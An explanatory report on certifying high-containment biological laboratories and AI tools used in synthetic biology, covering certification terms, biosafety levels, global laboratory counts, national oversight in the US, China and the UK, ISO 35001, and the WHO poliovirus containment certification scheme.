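# Global certification of biological laboratories and AI-enabled synthetic biology

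## What does it mean to certify a laboratory or an AI system used in biology?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a facility, organisation, person or product meets a specified standard. It lets people rely on something they cannot examine themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says certification can add to a firm's credibility with customers, and that in some industries law or contract requires it.

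An infection that escapes from a laboratory in one country can spread to others, and an AI system built in one country can be used in biology anywhere, so countries have to trust laboratories and developers they do not oversee. No international body certifies high-containment laboratories (those equipped for the more dangerous microbes) in general, although one scheme covers facilities that keep poliovirus. Nor does any international body certify AI systems that help design or build organisms. The case for international certification depends on what a certificate could establish, and people use the word loosely.

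To illustrate the distinctions, this section uses an invented research institute, Marlow, whose sixty staff study tuberculosis. It has one containment suite, several ordinary laboratory rooms and a freezer full of bacterial strains. Its scientists order synthetic DNA from a supplier, ask a chatbot about the literature and use a program that predicts protein shapes.

### Certification and its neighbours

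Marlow's director could write on the institute's website that the suite meets the national biosafety manual. That would be a declaration, because Marlow would be vouching for itself. A foundation that funds the research could send its own staff to look, but it would be a second party because it has a stake in the work. Certification needs a third party that is independent of Marlow and has no interest as a user in what Marlow produces. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, defines certification as "third-party attestation", which means that an outside body decides that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met and issues a statement to that effect. The vocabulary lists regulators among its examples of second parties because they represent users, so a government inspector's approval, however strict, may fall outside certification in the technical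 sense.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing laboratory or a certifying body is competent to do its work. The body that certifies Marlow may be accredited. Marlow may be accredited too, if it tests patients' samples for a hospital, but that accreditation would concern the reliability of its test results and would provide almost no evidence about whether bacteria can escape the building.

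A licence is legal permission from a government, and Marlow may not do the work without one. Lacking a certificate does not stop Marlow from doing the work unless a law or a funder requires one. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

Inspection means examining something to determine whether it meets requirements. An engineer might inspect Marlow's suite by measuring whether air flows only inward. Verification means gathering evidence to establish whether a claim is true or a requirement has been met. If Marlow reports that it destroyed forty vials in March, a verifier compares the freezer inventory with the sterilisation log and perhaps counts the remaining vials. Certifiers rely on inspection and verification, but both can also be done without certification.

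### The chain behind a certificate

The best-documented certification procedure is for management systems, meaning the policies, training, procedures and records by which an organisation runs itself. The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs this procedure, and IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, sets out the steps. Certifiers of products or people follow different rules, but the logic is much the same.

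Certification starts with a standard that contains requirements, and many respected documents contain none. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explained that nobody can be certified against ISO 26000, on social responsibility, because it offers only guidance. In biology, an auditor could fail Marlow for breaking a rule that staff shall test the air filters every twelve months and keep the results, but not on the basis of a manual's advice to "consider the risk of airborne droplets." ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk, is one candidate for a standard to certify against.

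Next, Marlow applies to a separate certification body, because ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. The application lists the scope of certification Marlow wants, its sites, its processes, any outsourced work that affects conformity, and any consultant who helped set up its management system. The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors review the documents and judge whether Marlow is ready. In the second, they visit the site, interview staff, watch procedures and read records. They must cite a specific requirement and evidence for every failing, and they may not suggest causes or remedies, presumably because they would then be auditing their own advice.

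Marlow must fix any major failings before it can receive a certificate, but it only needs a plan to correct minor ones. If the certification body cannot confirm within six months that Marlow has fixed a major failing, it must repeat the second stage. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

The procedure's own rules set out its limits. Auditors check only a sample of the available information, and their report must include a disclaimer to that effect. The process is not an audit of legal compliance. For an ordinary audit, Marlow agrees the dates in advance and may object to individual members of the team. These terms are sensible for a firm that wants to show customers it is well managed, but much less reassuring if the worry is that a laboratory has something to hide.

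ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that an accreditation body checks the assessor. This is usually the national accreditation body in the country where the certificate is issued. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Until recently, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) organised this for bodies that accredit certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) did so for those that accredit laboratories. IAF (2026) announced that their work would continue without interruption under a merged organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which launched on 1 January 2026.

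Even if Marlow's certificate satisfies every rule and the chain behind it is flawless, a foreign government may not have to accept it. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, points out that states recognise one another's statements of conformity only where a law or contract refers to the mutual recognition arrangement.

The certificate has a stated scope, which is where most misunderstandings begin. Marlow's might cover "management of biological risk in the containment suite". A visitor who sees it in the lobby could easily assume that it also covers the freezer, the DNA orders and the software, none of which the auditors examined. The certificate also has a term, normally three years. Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates, partly to ensure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026)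 requires the certificate to show the three-year date, but allows it to add that validity depends on yearly audits.

Those yearly visits are surveillance audits, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Auditors come on site but need not cover the whole system. They follow up matters such as earlier failings, complaints and changes. A fuller recertification audit follows in the third year. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, if it has told clients beforehand under what conditions it may do so.

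If Marlow stops meeting the requirements or refuses the audits, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem persists, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope, for example by excluding the suite but still certifying everything else. Only an authority with legal power over Marlow, not the certifier, can close the laboratory.

### What the certificate is about

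ISO/IEC allow many kinds of object to be assessed: products, processes, installations, designs, persons, organisations and claims. Five of these matter most here, and a pass for one is only weak evidence about the others.

| Object | Question for the assessor | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Does the facility perform as its specification requires? | Air flows into the suite and the filters hold |
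| Management system | Does the organisation control its risks in an orderly way? | Staff report accidents and managers act on the reports |
| Person | Is this individual competent for the job? | The biosafety officer has passed an examination |
| Product | Does this item meet its specification? | The ventilated cabinet in which staff handle cultures |
| Activity | Does the laboratory do this kind of work as the standard requires? | Growing tuberculosis bacteria in quantity |

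Calling a laboratory "certified" means little without saying what was certified and against which standard. A laboratory's building can be sound when its working practices are not, and the reverse is also true. For example, staff may prop open the doors of a new building with perfect airflow, or a well-run institute may occupy a suite with a cracked seal.

Choosing what to certify is harder for AI systems. A product certificate would apply to one version of Marlow's protein program, and the developer may release another next month. If the program is an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, so copies will circulate that no assessor has seen. A management-system certificate would instead cover how the developer tests and releases its models, but determining what any given model can do would still require separate evaluations.

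### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release of biological agents, while biosecurity means preventing theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of agents, knowledge or tools. A locked door serves both, but a laboratory can easily have one without the other. If a trusted technician at Marlow carries a sealed vial home to sell, biosecurity has failed, even though the airflow, filters and protective clothing may all have worked.

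Laboratories grade their containment in four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. The usual reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish as guidelines. Each level combines working practices, protective equipment and facility design.

- BSL-1 suits well-understood agents that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Staff typically work on open benches, as University of Delaware's *Biosafety Levels* describes.
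- BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk that infect people who swallow them, or through the skin and mucous membranes.
- BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when someone breathes them in. Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?* mentions special containment equipment and controlled access.
- BSL-4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air and for which, in the summary of the supplier Innovative Research's *Biosafety Levels*, no treatment exists.

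Laboratories at the two upper levels, or their national equivalents, are called "high-containment". Higher levels give more protection to staff, the environment and the community, according to the manual's text as reproduced in Augusta University's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*. Because the scale measures biosafety, a certificate that Marlow's suite meets BSL-3 would show little about whether Marlow vets its employees or whether its experiments should happen at all.

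A microbe doesn't have a fixed biosafety level either. Lab Manager, in an explanation updated in September 2026, stresses that the level comes from a risk assessment, so the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. Marlow might reasonably prepare patients' samples at BSL-2 and grow large cultures of the same bacterium at BSL-3. An assessor who certifies the rooms has not yet checked whether Marlow does the right work in them.

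### Synthetic biology and two kinds of AI system

Synthetic biology is the design and redesign of biological parts for chosen functions. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with older, more ad hoc genetic modification and names a repeating cycle of design, build, test and learn as one of the field's principles. Suppose that Marlow wants harmless bacteria that glow when drinking water contains arsenic. Its scientists design a stretch of DNA, buy it and insert it, test whether the bacteria glow, and use the result to improve the design. The work is AI-enabled if AI helps substantially with any of these steps. *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology* (Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues, 2025) describes BioAutomata, a system that uses AI to guide every step of the cycle with limited human supervision.

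Most of the AI help comes from two kinds of system, general-purpose language models and biological design tools. A general-purpose language model learns mainly from text and produces text. Marlow's staff might ask one to summarise ten papers or translate a Portuguese abstract. A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or generates sequences, structures or functions. The best-known example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its developers have applied it to the whole set of known human proteins.

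Sabra and colleagues connect this difference to risk. They say language models mostly make expert knowledge available to less expert people, while design tools expand what a capable user can make. They also report disagreement about whether the two need separate rules or whether the greater danger lies in using them together. The boundary between them is already unclear. CRISPR-GPT is a language model that plans gene-editing experiments, and BioMARS joins language models to laboratory robots. Certifying only one component of such a system would not assess how the components work together.

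### Where the combined idea appears

The proposal for global certification as part of governing AI-enabled synthetic biology comes from a brief table entry in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024). Undheim reviewed 204 publications and arranged the governance options in a table, with rows running from the global level down to citizens and columns from "precautionary", which he describes as command-and-control and hard law, to laissez-faire. "Certification (BSL-framework)" appears in the global, precautionary cell.

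He does not say who would certify, what certification would cover or what the penalties would be. Nor does he explain how a state would become bound, a basic question for an item listed under hard law. The words in brackets also suggest that the item is about laboratories. AI audits appear in a different cell, next to the screening of DNA orders, as something companies do. So even here, readers have to add the idea of global certification of AI systems themselves.

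Undheim gives a reason for treating the two subjects together. Earlier work on biological risk assumed that only highly advanced laboratories could develop pathogens. If AI improves everyone's abilities, he argues, mediocre laboratories could want to do BSL-3 or BSL-4 work before their facilities and habits justify it. Where national controls are absent, more BSL-2 laboratories "might be tempted to think they can take on more advanced work, too quickly". He adds that neither the American manual nor the World Health Organization's laboratory manual mentions precautions about AI.

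This is a conjecture, which he signals with "if" and "might" throughout. He cites no laboratory that has overreached in this way, and he concedes that doing so would break the rules in most cases. Only five of the papers he reviewed, plus a magazine article and an editorial, dealt with the effect of generative AI on synthetic biology, and he concludes that evidence of a large effect is scarce. He also cites the more than 88,000 laboratories accredited under ILAC, but that figure is a poor guide to scale because the accreditation concerns competence in testing of any kind, including analysing concrete.

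The mechanism is still plausible, and it concerns legitimate scientists who misjudge their own limits rather than terrorists using chatbots. Suppose an AI assistant makes a demanding experiment look routine, and a team in Marlow's BSL-2 rooms tries it. If Marlow's certificate lists the activities it covers, the experiment is plainly outside its scope. The certifier might find out at the next surveillance audit, perhaps eleven months later, but only if the audit samples that project. Certifying the AI assistant would not have helped much, because its developer has no way of knowing which room the user is working in.

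## Who checks high-containment laboratories today?

National governments do almost all the checking of high-containment laboratories, each under its own rules. No one keeps a complete international list of these laboratories, so a worldwide certifier would first have to identify them. Estimates of the number of BSL-4 laboratories, the smallest and most conspicuous group, range from 43 to 110, and the number of BSL-3 laboratories is much less certain.

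### Counting the laboratories

The most detailed public count of BSL-4 laboratories comes from Global BioLabs, a project that began mapping them in May 2021. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 69 in 27 countries at the start of 2023, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Of the 69, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Some of the planned laboratories may have been built since.

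The researchers started from earlier studies, searched institutions' websites and the scientific literature, wrote to the laboratories to confirm the details, and asked an international group of experts to review the result. Because countries disagree about what maximum containment is, they used the World Health Organization's (WHO) criteria. For the 2023 edition they added "BSL-3+" laboratories, which are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions for riskier work.

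| Region | BSL-4 operating | BSL-4 planned or under construction | BSL-3+ operating | BSL-3+ planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| North America | 12 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 55 | 2 |

Most of the new BSL-4 construction is in Asia, and India alone has announced four laboratories to add to its existing two. Of the 46 BSL-4 laboratories with known floor space, 22 have less than 200 square metres, about the area of a singles tennis court, and only nine have more than 1,000. About three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories are in towns or cities, with more than 50,000 people living within 2.5 miles.

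Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories with a known owner, 41 are government public-health institutes, 13 are mainly defence laboratories, 10 belong to universities and 2 are private. A national inspector at a BSL-4 laboratory is therefore usually examining another arm of the same government, whereas certification requires an independent third party.

Other counts differ widely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Global BioLabs figure with a WHO count of 43 and the 110 that Muluneh and colleagues reported in 2025. Definitions and the treatment of unfinished buildings probably account for some of the gap. Even for the United States alone, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five BSL-4 laboratories in 2008, while the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve, including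 three under construction and two it could not confirm.

BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count than BSL-4 laboratories because there are far more of them and many do routine work. Hospitals and national reference laboratories use BSL-3 rooms to diagnose tuberculosis and other infections, and they have little reason to publish papers about it. When Peters (2018) tried to build a global database, the available information was about BSL-4 laboratories and did not cover the spread of BSL-3 laboratories.

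It is also unclear what to count. Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022), in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, counted institutions by searching about two million English-language articles from 2006 to 2021 for mentions of BSL-3 work and checking which institution had done it. They found 148 institutions in the United States, 69 in China and only five in the United Kingdom. The British figure is almost certainly an undercount, because they deliberately put certainty about each institution ahead of completeness. They also cite a Government Accountability Office count of more than 1,300 American BSL-3 laboratories registered to handle certain dangerous agents. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States, or about 1,650. These American figures could all be roughly right, since one university may house dozens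 of laboratories and several research groups may share one containment suite.

"BSL-3+" is a label that laboratories give themselves. International guidelines define the four ordinary levels but not this one, and King's College London found that the documents recommending it list different requirements. One laboratory might add exit showers and exhaust air filters, while another adds staff training and tighter access control. The most common pathogen in these laboratories is highly pathogenic bird flu, but scientists have also used the laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible or virulent. Little or no research shows that the additions give enough protection for such work. A certifier could confirm that a laboratory has the extra equipment it claims, but not that it meets "BSL-3+", because the label has no agreed standard.

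### What the country scores measure

King's College London also scored the 27 countries that have or plan BSL-4 laboratories. The scorecard has 41 metrics worth 48 points: 20 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and 10 for oversight of dual-use research, which is peaceful research whose results someone could misuse. A typical metric gives one point if national law deals with a subject, such as keeping an inventory of pathogens. Guidance documents and voluntary guidelines generally earn no points. The researchers warn that the scores do not measure how well a country enforces its laws or whether laboratories obey them, and that the scores leave out local or in-house rules that are stricter than national law.

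Twenty-one countries scored high on biosafety and 12 on biosecurity. Only Canada scored high on dual-use research. Canada also had the highest total, 46, followed by the United States with 42 and Australia and the United Kingdom with 40 each. China had 33. Saudi Arabia had the lowest total, 3, followed by Gabon, which already operates a BSL-4 laboratory, with 4.

The method depends heavily on the legal form of a country's rules. Switzerland got six points out of 18 for biosecurity and Germany nine, while Kazakhstan got 13 and China 15. The scores are more useful for finding places where an inspector would have no rule to enforce than for comparing how well laboratories are protected against theft. For example, only France and the United States got the point for measures on screening DNA orders.

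The researchers ranked the same 27 countries on general quality of government, as a rough guide to whether they can carry out their policies, using indexes from bodies such as the World Bank and Transparency International. Countries in the lower half had 12 of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories but 10 of the 18 planned or under construction. The ranking compares these countries only with one another, so a low-ranked country is not necessarily badly governed by world standards.

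### The United States: control by list

The United States lost one point out of 20 on biosafety because it has no national biosafety oversight body. But it strictly regulates a list of organisms and toxins called "select agents", including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Any organisation that wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which is run jointly by CDC, the public-health agency, and the Department of Agriculture. At the end of 2024, according to the programme's annual report, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had permission to handle the agents. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies, and in 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law barred from access.

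Government staff inspect the laboratories. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, slightly fewer than one per registered organisation, though some organisations may have had several and others none. BSL-4 laboratories must also verify their facilities every year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024) reported a new footnote defining "annual" as every 365 days, so a laboratory that tests in January cannot wait until December of the following year to test again.

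If inspectors find serious breaches of the rules, the organisation can enter a voluntary programme to correct them under close monitoring. The government can also suspend or revoke its registration, refer the case for possible fines, or alert the FBI to a potential crime. In 2024 the government did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One organisation entered the correction programme, and the government referred one to Agriculture Department investigators and notified the FBI of 14 matters. Without the findings of individual inspections, these figures could equally reflect good compliance or lenient enforcement.

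The programme's managers report no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no known illness among the public from regulated work. This does not rule out workers who fell ill and recovered, and it does not cover near misses. Garbuglia and colleagues recount that in 2014 CDC's own staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly, and that a CDC laboratory contaminated a mild flu strain with the dangerous H5N1 and sent it to another institution, which discovered the mistake.

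The larger weakness is that, as Schuerger and colleagues point out, some pathogens that need BSL-3 precautions are not on the select agent list. A second set of rules, from the National Institutes of Health, applies to institutions that receive federal money for experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), but a laboratory can fall outside both sets. The tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent, so if Marlow, the invented institute from the previous section, were in Ohio and funded entirely by private donations, it could grow the bacterium in quantity without registering under either set of rules.

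The list also changes. In January 2025 the government removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) explains. A laboratory that held only the removed agents no longer has to register. *Brucella* bacteria caused an outbreak in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, which Garbuglia and colleagues link to expired disinfectant at a veterinary institute. Local health authorities had reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

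Besides shortening the list of select agents, the government's plan in the Federal Register (2024) covered facility verification, systems for decontaminating liquid waste, restricted experiments and the reporting of select agents that people discover unexpectedly. The verification rules would have applied to registered BSL-3 laboratories. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule, settled only the list and left the other changes for a separate action. In September 2026, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), CDC asked for comments on a standard form for reporting discoveries. Registration can miss pathogens that people have forgotten they hold. In 2014, vials dating from 1946 to 1964, including some that contained smallpox, turned up in an unsecured government storeroom in Maryland.

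Inspection also depends on public money. The programme aims to send out final inspection reports within 30 business days. APHIS, the Agriculture Department agency that helps run the programme, noted that both agencies involved had met this target at least 95% of the time for six or more years up to 2024. In 2025 they met it for 88% of 164 reports. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) acknowledged that funding lapsed at both parent departments that year. Reports still took 19 business days on average, so the disruption seems to have been modest.

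### China and the United Kingdom

China's main control is a requirement that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories obtain national accreditation. The country's accreditation body is the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment. This accreditation concerns biosafety and works more like a licence than like the voluntary recognition of competence described earlier. The underlying regulations date from 2004, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set out criteria for supervision, procedures for handling pathogens and legal liability for breaking the rules. Garbuglia and colleagues report that updates between 2016 and 2018 added detail, especially on staff safety.

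A rule based on biosafety level should cover a privately funded BSL-3 laboratory whatever organism it grows, which the American list does not. But it would miss a BSL-2 laboratory that takes on BSL-3 work, the case that worried Undheim. China's laws also paid little attention to the purpose of experiments, at least when King's College London gave the country 18 points out of 20 for biosafety and none out of ten for dual-use research. In China too, laboratories are close to the government that inspects them. Most of the Chinese institutions that Schuerger and colleagues identified were state laboratories, military hospitals or universities with close government ties.

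Laboratory oversight in the United Kingdom starts from the employer's duty to protect workers. Private laboratories, like other employers, must follow the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, enforces these rules and can order dangerous work to stop. Laboratories also need a licence to work with specified animal pathogens such as foot-and-mouth virus. In 2007 that virus escaped through a damaged wastewater pipe at a British high-containment site and caused an outbreak, so checks need to extend well beyond the room where people handle cultures.

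How often laboratories must renew their licences varies even among countries with developed systems. Garbuglia and colleagues report that Canada requires renewal every year and Australia every three years, while England and Germany issue permanent licences. Permanent licensing is not necessarily lax, but it sets no date by which a laboratory must requalify, so oversight depends on inspection. Garbuglia and colleagues did not analyse national legislation in detail or consult the authorities, so their comparison is best read as an outline.

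The British system only partly addresses which experiments should be done. The United Kingdom scored five out of ten on dual-use research. It received two points because research funders review proposals, and one each for awareness-raising, whistleblower protection and self-governance by scientists. King's College London found no law dedicated to such research and no national body responsible for overseeing it.

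### The WHO manual and ISO 35001

Two international documents come closest to a common set of expectations. In the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, the WHO asks laboratories to begin with a risk assessment and choose precautions that suit the hazard, the procedure and local conditions, rather than simply apply those prescribed for a fixed containment level.

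The manual is guidance, and Schuerger and colleagues note that countries and researchers have to put it into practice themselves. This flexibility makes sense for a clinic that cannot afford equipment it does not need, but it gives a certifier fewer firm requirements to check a laboratory against. Countries can also assess the same risk differently. Garbuglia and colleagues report that, for diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, France, Germany and the United Kingdom recommend BSL-4, the United States and South Africa allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria and Turkey recommend BSL-2.

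ISO 35001, published in 2019, sets requirements for managing biological risk that an auditor can check. They include risk assessment, training, incident records, maintenance, inventories, emergency plans and the reliability of staff. If Marlow decided to start work on a second pathogen, the clause on managing change would require it to review its procedures and safety measures, tell the staff about the new organism and train them where necessary. An auditor could ask for the review and the training records, and cite a failing if they did not exist.

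The auditor would not decide whether Marlow should have the pathogen, and a certificate would not establish that the suite could contain it. Garbuglia and colleagues conclude that no current certification system has the authority to verify the structural integrity of a laboratory building or to assess the laboratory's specific activities in detail. They also say that governments generally don't require certification before authorising a laboratory.

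There is still a reasonable case for ISO 35001. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3% of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, according to a review cited by Garbuglia and colleagues, and training and incident reporting are aimed at such errors. Global BioLabs recommends that laboratories doing high-consequence work adopt the standard, but uptake is limited. Garbuglia and colleagues give no number of certificates, and they report that some European countries have no accredited body able to carry out the audits.

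### What crosses borders

Mutual recognition already allows laboratory test results to be accepted in other countries. An accreditation body in one country assesses a laboratory's competence to perform particular tests, usually against ISO/IEC 17025 or, for medical laboratories, ISO 15189. Accreditation bodies elsewhere evaluate that body and agree to treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. A hospital abroad can then rely on Marlow's tuberculosis result without repeating the test or sending its own assessors. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, ILAC's successor, now coordinates this arrangement.

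The arrangement is based on evidence about the accuracy of laboratories' results. For instance, an outside organiser may send laboratories identical samples and compare their answers. Medical accreditation gives some attention to safety, but Garbuglia and colleagues state that it cannot replace certification of containment. A foreign regulator's acceptance of Marlow's results does not cover Marlow's building or choice of experiments.

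National biosafety regulators can compare their approaches through the International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators. King's College London lists it among several informal groups that have limited membership or lack the authority or resources to require meaningful changes. Members can learn how other countries license laboratories, but membership does not oblige them to recognise those licences.

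## Where do international bodies already certify or inspect laboratories?

International bodies check laboratories that keep poliovirus, smallpox virus or rinderpest virus, which causes cattle plague. The world has eradicated smallpox and rinderpest and has nearly eradicated polio. Governments agreed to eliminate each disease, then had to decide what to do with the virus kept in freezers. The poliovirus scheme is the largest of the three and issues certificates in stages, so it is the best guide to how a worldwide laboratory certificate might work. By 3 August 2026, 10 of its 70 facilities had earned the full certificate.

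### Why eradication created the poliovirus scheme

Poliovirus comes in three types. The Global Commission for the Certification of the Eradication of Poliomyelitis, an independent body that reports to the head of WHO, declared wild type 2 eradicated in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019. Wild type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of governments with WHO and five other organisations, runs the campaign against it.

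Stopping the spread of polio makes a later laboratory accident more dangerous. WHO (2022) explains why in the fourth edition of its *Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment*, known as GAPIV. Once the virus stops circulating, governments have less reason to pay for vaccination. Some will keep coverage high, others will let it fall, and some may stop vaccinating altogether. More people would then lack immunity, and a virus that escaped from a laboratory could start spreading again.

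The surest protection is to keep no poliovirus, but vaccine factories need it because they make the injected polio vaccine by growing live virus in bulk and then killing it. Other laboratories need the virus to check vaccines, run diagnostic tests or study antiviral drugs. A newer kind of vaccine, made from empty virus shells that cannot replicate, would let many facilities give up live virus, but GPEI does not expect it before 2029 (*Key Points About Poliovirus Containment*, 2025).

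A millilitre of concentrated virus in a vaccine factory can contain about 100 billion infectious units, and about ten units of wild virus are enough to infect half of the unvaccinated infants who swallow them. Vaccinated adults are more resistant, but the virus can still infect their gut. A worker can therefore carry it home without feeling ill, which WHO considers the most likely way for it to reach the community.

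Poliovirus has already escaped containment at vaccine plants. In a webinar on containment, the virologist Philip Minor described how the vaccine maker GSK discharged 45 litres of live type 3 virus into a river in 2014. In 2017, an accident at a Dutch vaccine plant exposed two workers to wild type 2 virus, which no longer existed outside laboratories and factories. One of them excreted the virus for 29 days.

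For now, laboratories are a minor source of polio. GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2025) reports 161 cases caused by circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus in 2025, up to mid-November. Such strains arise when the weakened virus in oral vaccine mutates as it spreads among people with too little immunity. Containment protects against a risk that will grow if the eradication campaign succeeds, which may be why some governments have been slow to fund it.

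### What the containment standard requires

GAPIV has three kinds of safeguard. Facility safeguards are precautions inside the laboratory. Immunisation safeguards require enough of the surrounding population to be vaccinated that an escaped virus would not spread far. Environmental safeguards concern nearby sanitation, sewage treatment and population density. A laboratory with flawless facility safeguards would not qualify in a country with poor vaccination coverage, so certification depends partly on conditions its managers cannot control.

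*Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (2025), a study by the US national authority for containment, part of CDC, describes how these conditions were checked in the United States. One requirement is more than 90% coverage with at least two doses of injected vaccine, so CDC staff looked up childhood vaccination rates in the counties within 100 kilometres of each facility. They also confirmed that the local sewage works had permits.

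The facility requirements consist of 158 clauses in 14 groups, covering topics such as risk assessment, training, protective clothing, decontamination and accident reporting. They take the same management-system approach as ISO 35001, but some clauses set physical requirements. For example, facilities must have a hand-washing sink that staff can use without touching it, and they must filter exhaust air unless the authority approves an alternative for small quantities of virus.

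The previous edition, from 2015, was more prescriptive. It required staff to leave through a shower, whereas GAPIV lets a facility choose controls that suit its risks and justify them. WHO also no longer requires facilities to be in areas with closed sewers and at least two stages of sewage treatment, although they must still make the most of local features that would slow the virus's spread.

This flexibility did not make certification easier in the United States. Facilities averaged six failings in CDC's final-stage audits against the 2015 edition and 11 in audits against GAPIV. One facility with no failings under the 2015 edition had six under GAPIV. The comparison is rough, because only three facilities went through each set of audits and GAPIV added 23 clauses. Still, a convincing risk assessment, unlike a shower that is installed once, takes expertise and needs regular revision.

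The scheme has three certificates, which GPEI describes in this order:

- A *certificate of participation* admits a facility to the process. The country must already meet the immunisation and environmental safeguards, and the national authority and the Global Commission must consider the facility suitable.
- An *interim certificate of containment* lets a facility carry on working if it broadly complies with GAPIV and has effective alternative controls where it falls short.
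- A *certificate of containment* confirms that the facility complies fully.

A certificate of participation is therefore weak evidence about a laboratory's building or staff. A country could truthfully announce that all its facilities were "in the certification scheme" even if none had passed an audit.

### One facility's route to a certificate

Suppose that Marlow, the invented institute, takes over a small research group that tests antiviral drugs and has wild type 2 poliovirus in its freezer. Every country is supposed to survey the laboratories that might hold the virus, and a national coordinator keeps the inventory. Marlow must declare its vials. It may also have to declare old stool or sewage samples collected for other purposes, because they may contain the virus if they come from a time and place where it circulated.

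Marlow can destroy the virus, transfer it to another approved facility or apply to keep it. To keep it, Marlow must persuade the health ministry or another national authority that its work serves a critical function, such as vaccine production, diagnosis or crucial research. If the authority agrees, it designates the facility, and Marlow can apply for a certificate of participation. Auditors applying ISO 35001 would not assess whether the institute needs the organism.

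Next, the national authority for containment audits the facility. In the United States, the audit has the usual two stages, with the first held by video. A typical audit took nine auditor-days, equivalent to three auditors working for three days. Marlow would have to explain the root cause of every failing and propose a correction. CDC staff acknowledge that they may have missed failings because they see only a sample.

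The national authority then sends its audit to the Containment Working Group, a panel under the Global Commission. The group reviews the file and makes a recommendation. The Commission then decides whether to endorse the certificate. After that, the national authority reassesses Marlow every year. In consultation with the Commission, it can suspend or revoke the certificate if Marlow stops complying or if a breach infects or exposes someone.

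This arrangement combines national inspection with an outside check. CDC brought in an external lead auditor to assess its own poliovirus laboratory. The Commission is independent of the country concerned, but its working group judges audits and reports that the national authority has prepared. WHO does not list facility visits among the group's tasks.

WHO seems to have considered a more international model. WHO (2014) titled one annex of its draft third edition "International certification of essential poliovirus facilities". In the published edition, WHO (2015) changed the title to refer to WHO verification of facilities that already had certificates. GAPIV has no such annex, because the certification scheme has superseded it. The change of title suggests a shift from certification by an international body towards national certification with international endorsement, though the titles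 alone do not show how much the substance changed.

### Progress since 2025

A facility in Belgium received the first full certificate for poliovirus containment in March 2025, about ten years after WHO published the third edition of its containment plan. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2025) recorded two full certificates by September of that year. GPEI's 2026 updates showed four in January, nine in March and ten in August.

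| Date | Designated facilities | Interim certificates | Full certificates | Full certificates added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | 71 | 16 | 2 | – |
| 27 January 2026 | 70 | 15 | 4 | Australia, Republic of Korea |
| 17 March 2026 | 70 | 11 | 9 | Belgium (second facility), Canada, France, Hungary, Indonesia |
| 3 August 2026 | 70 | 12 | 10 | Japan |

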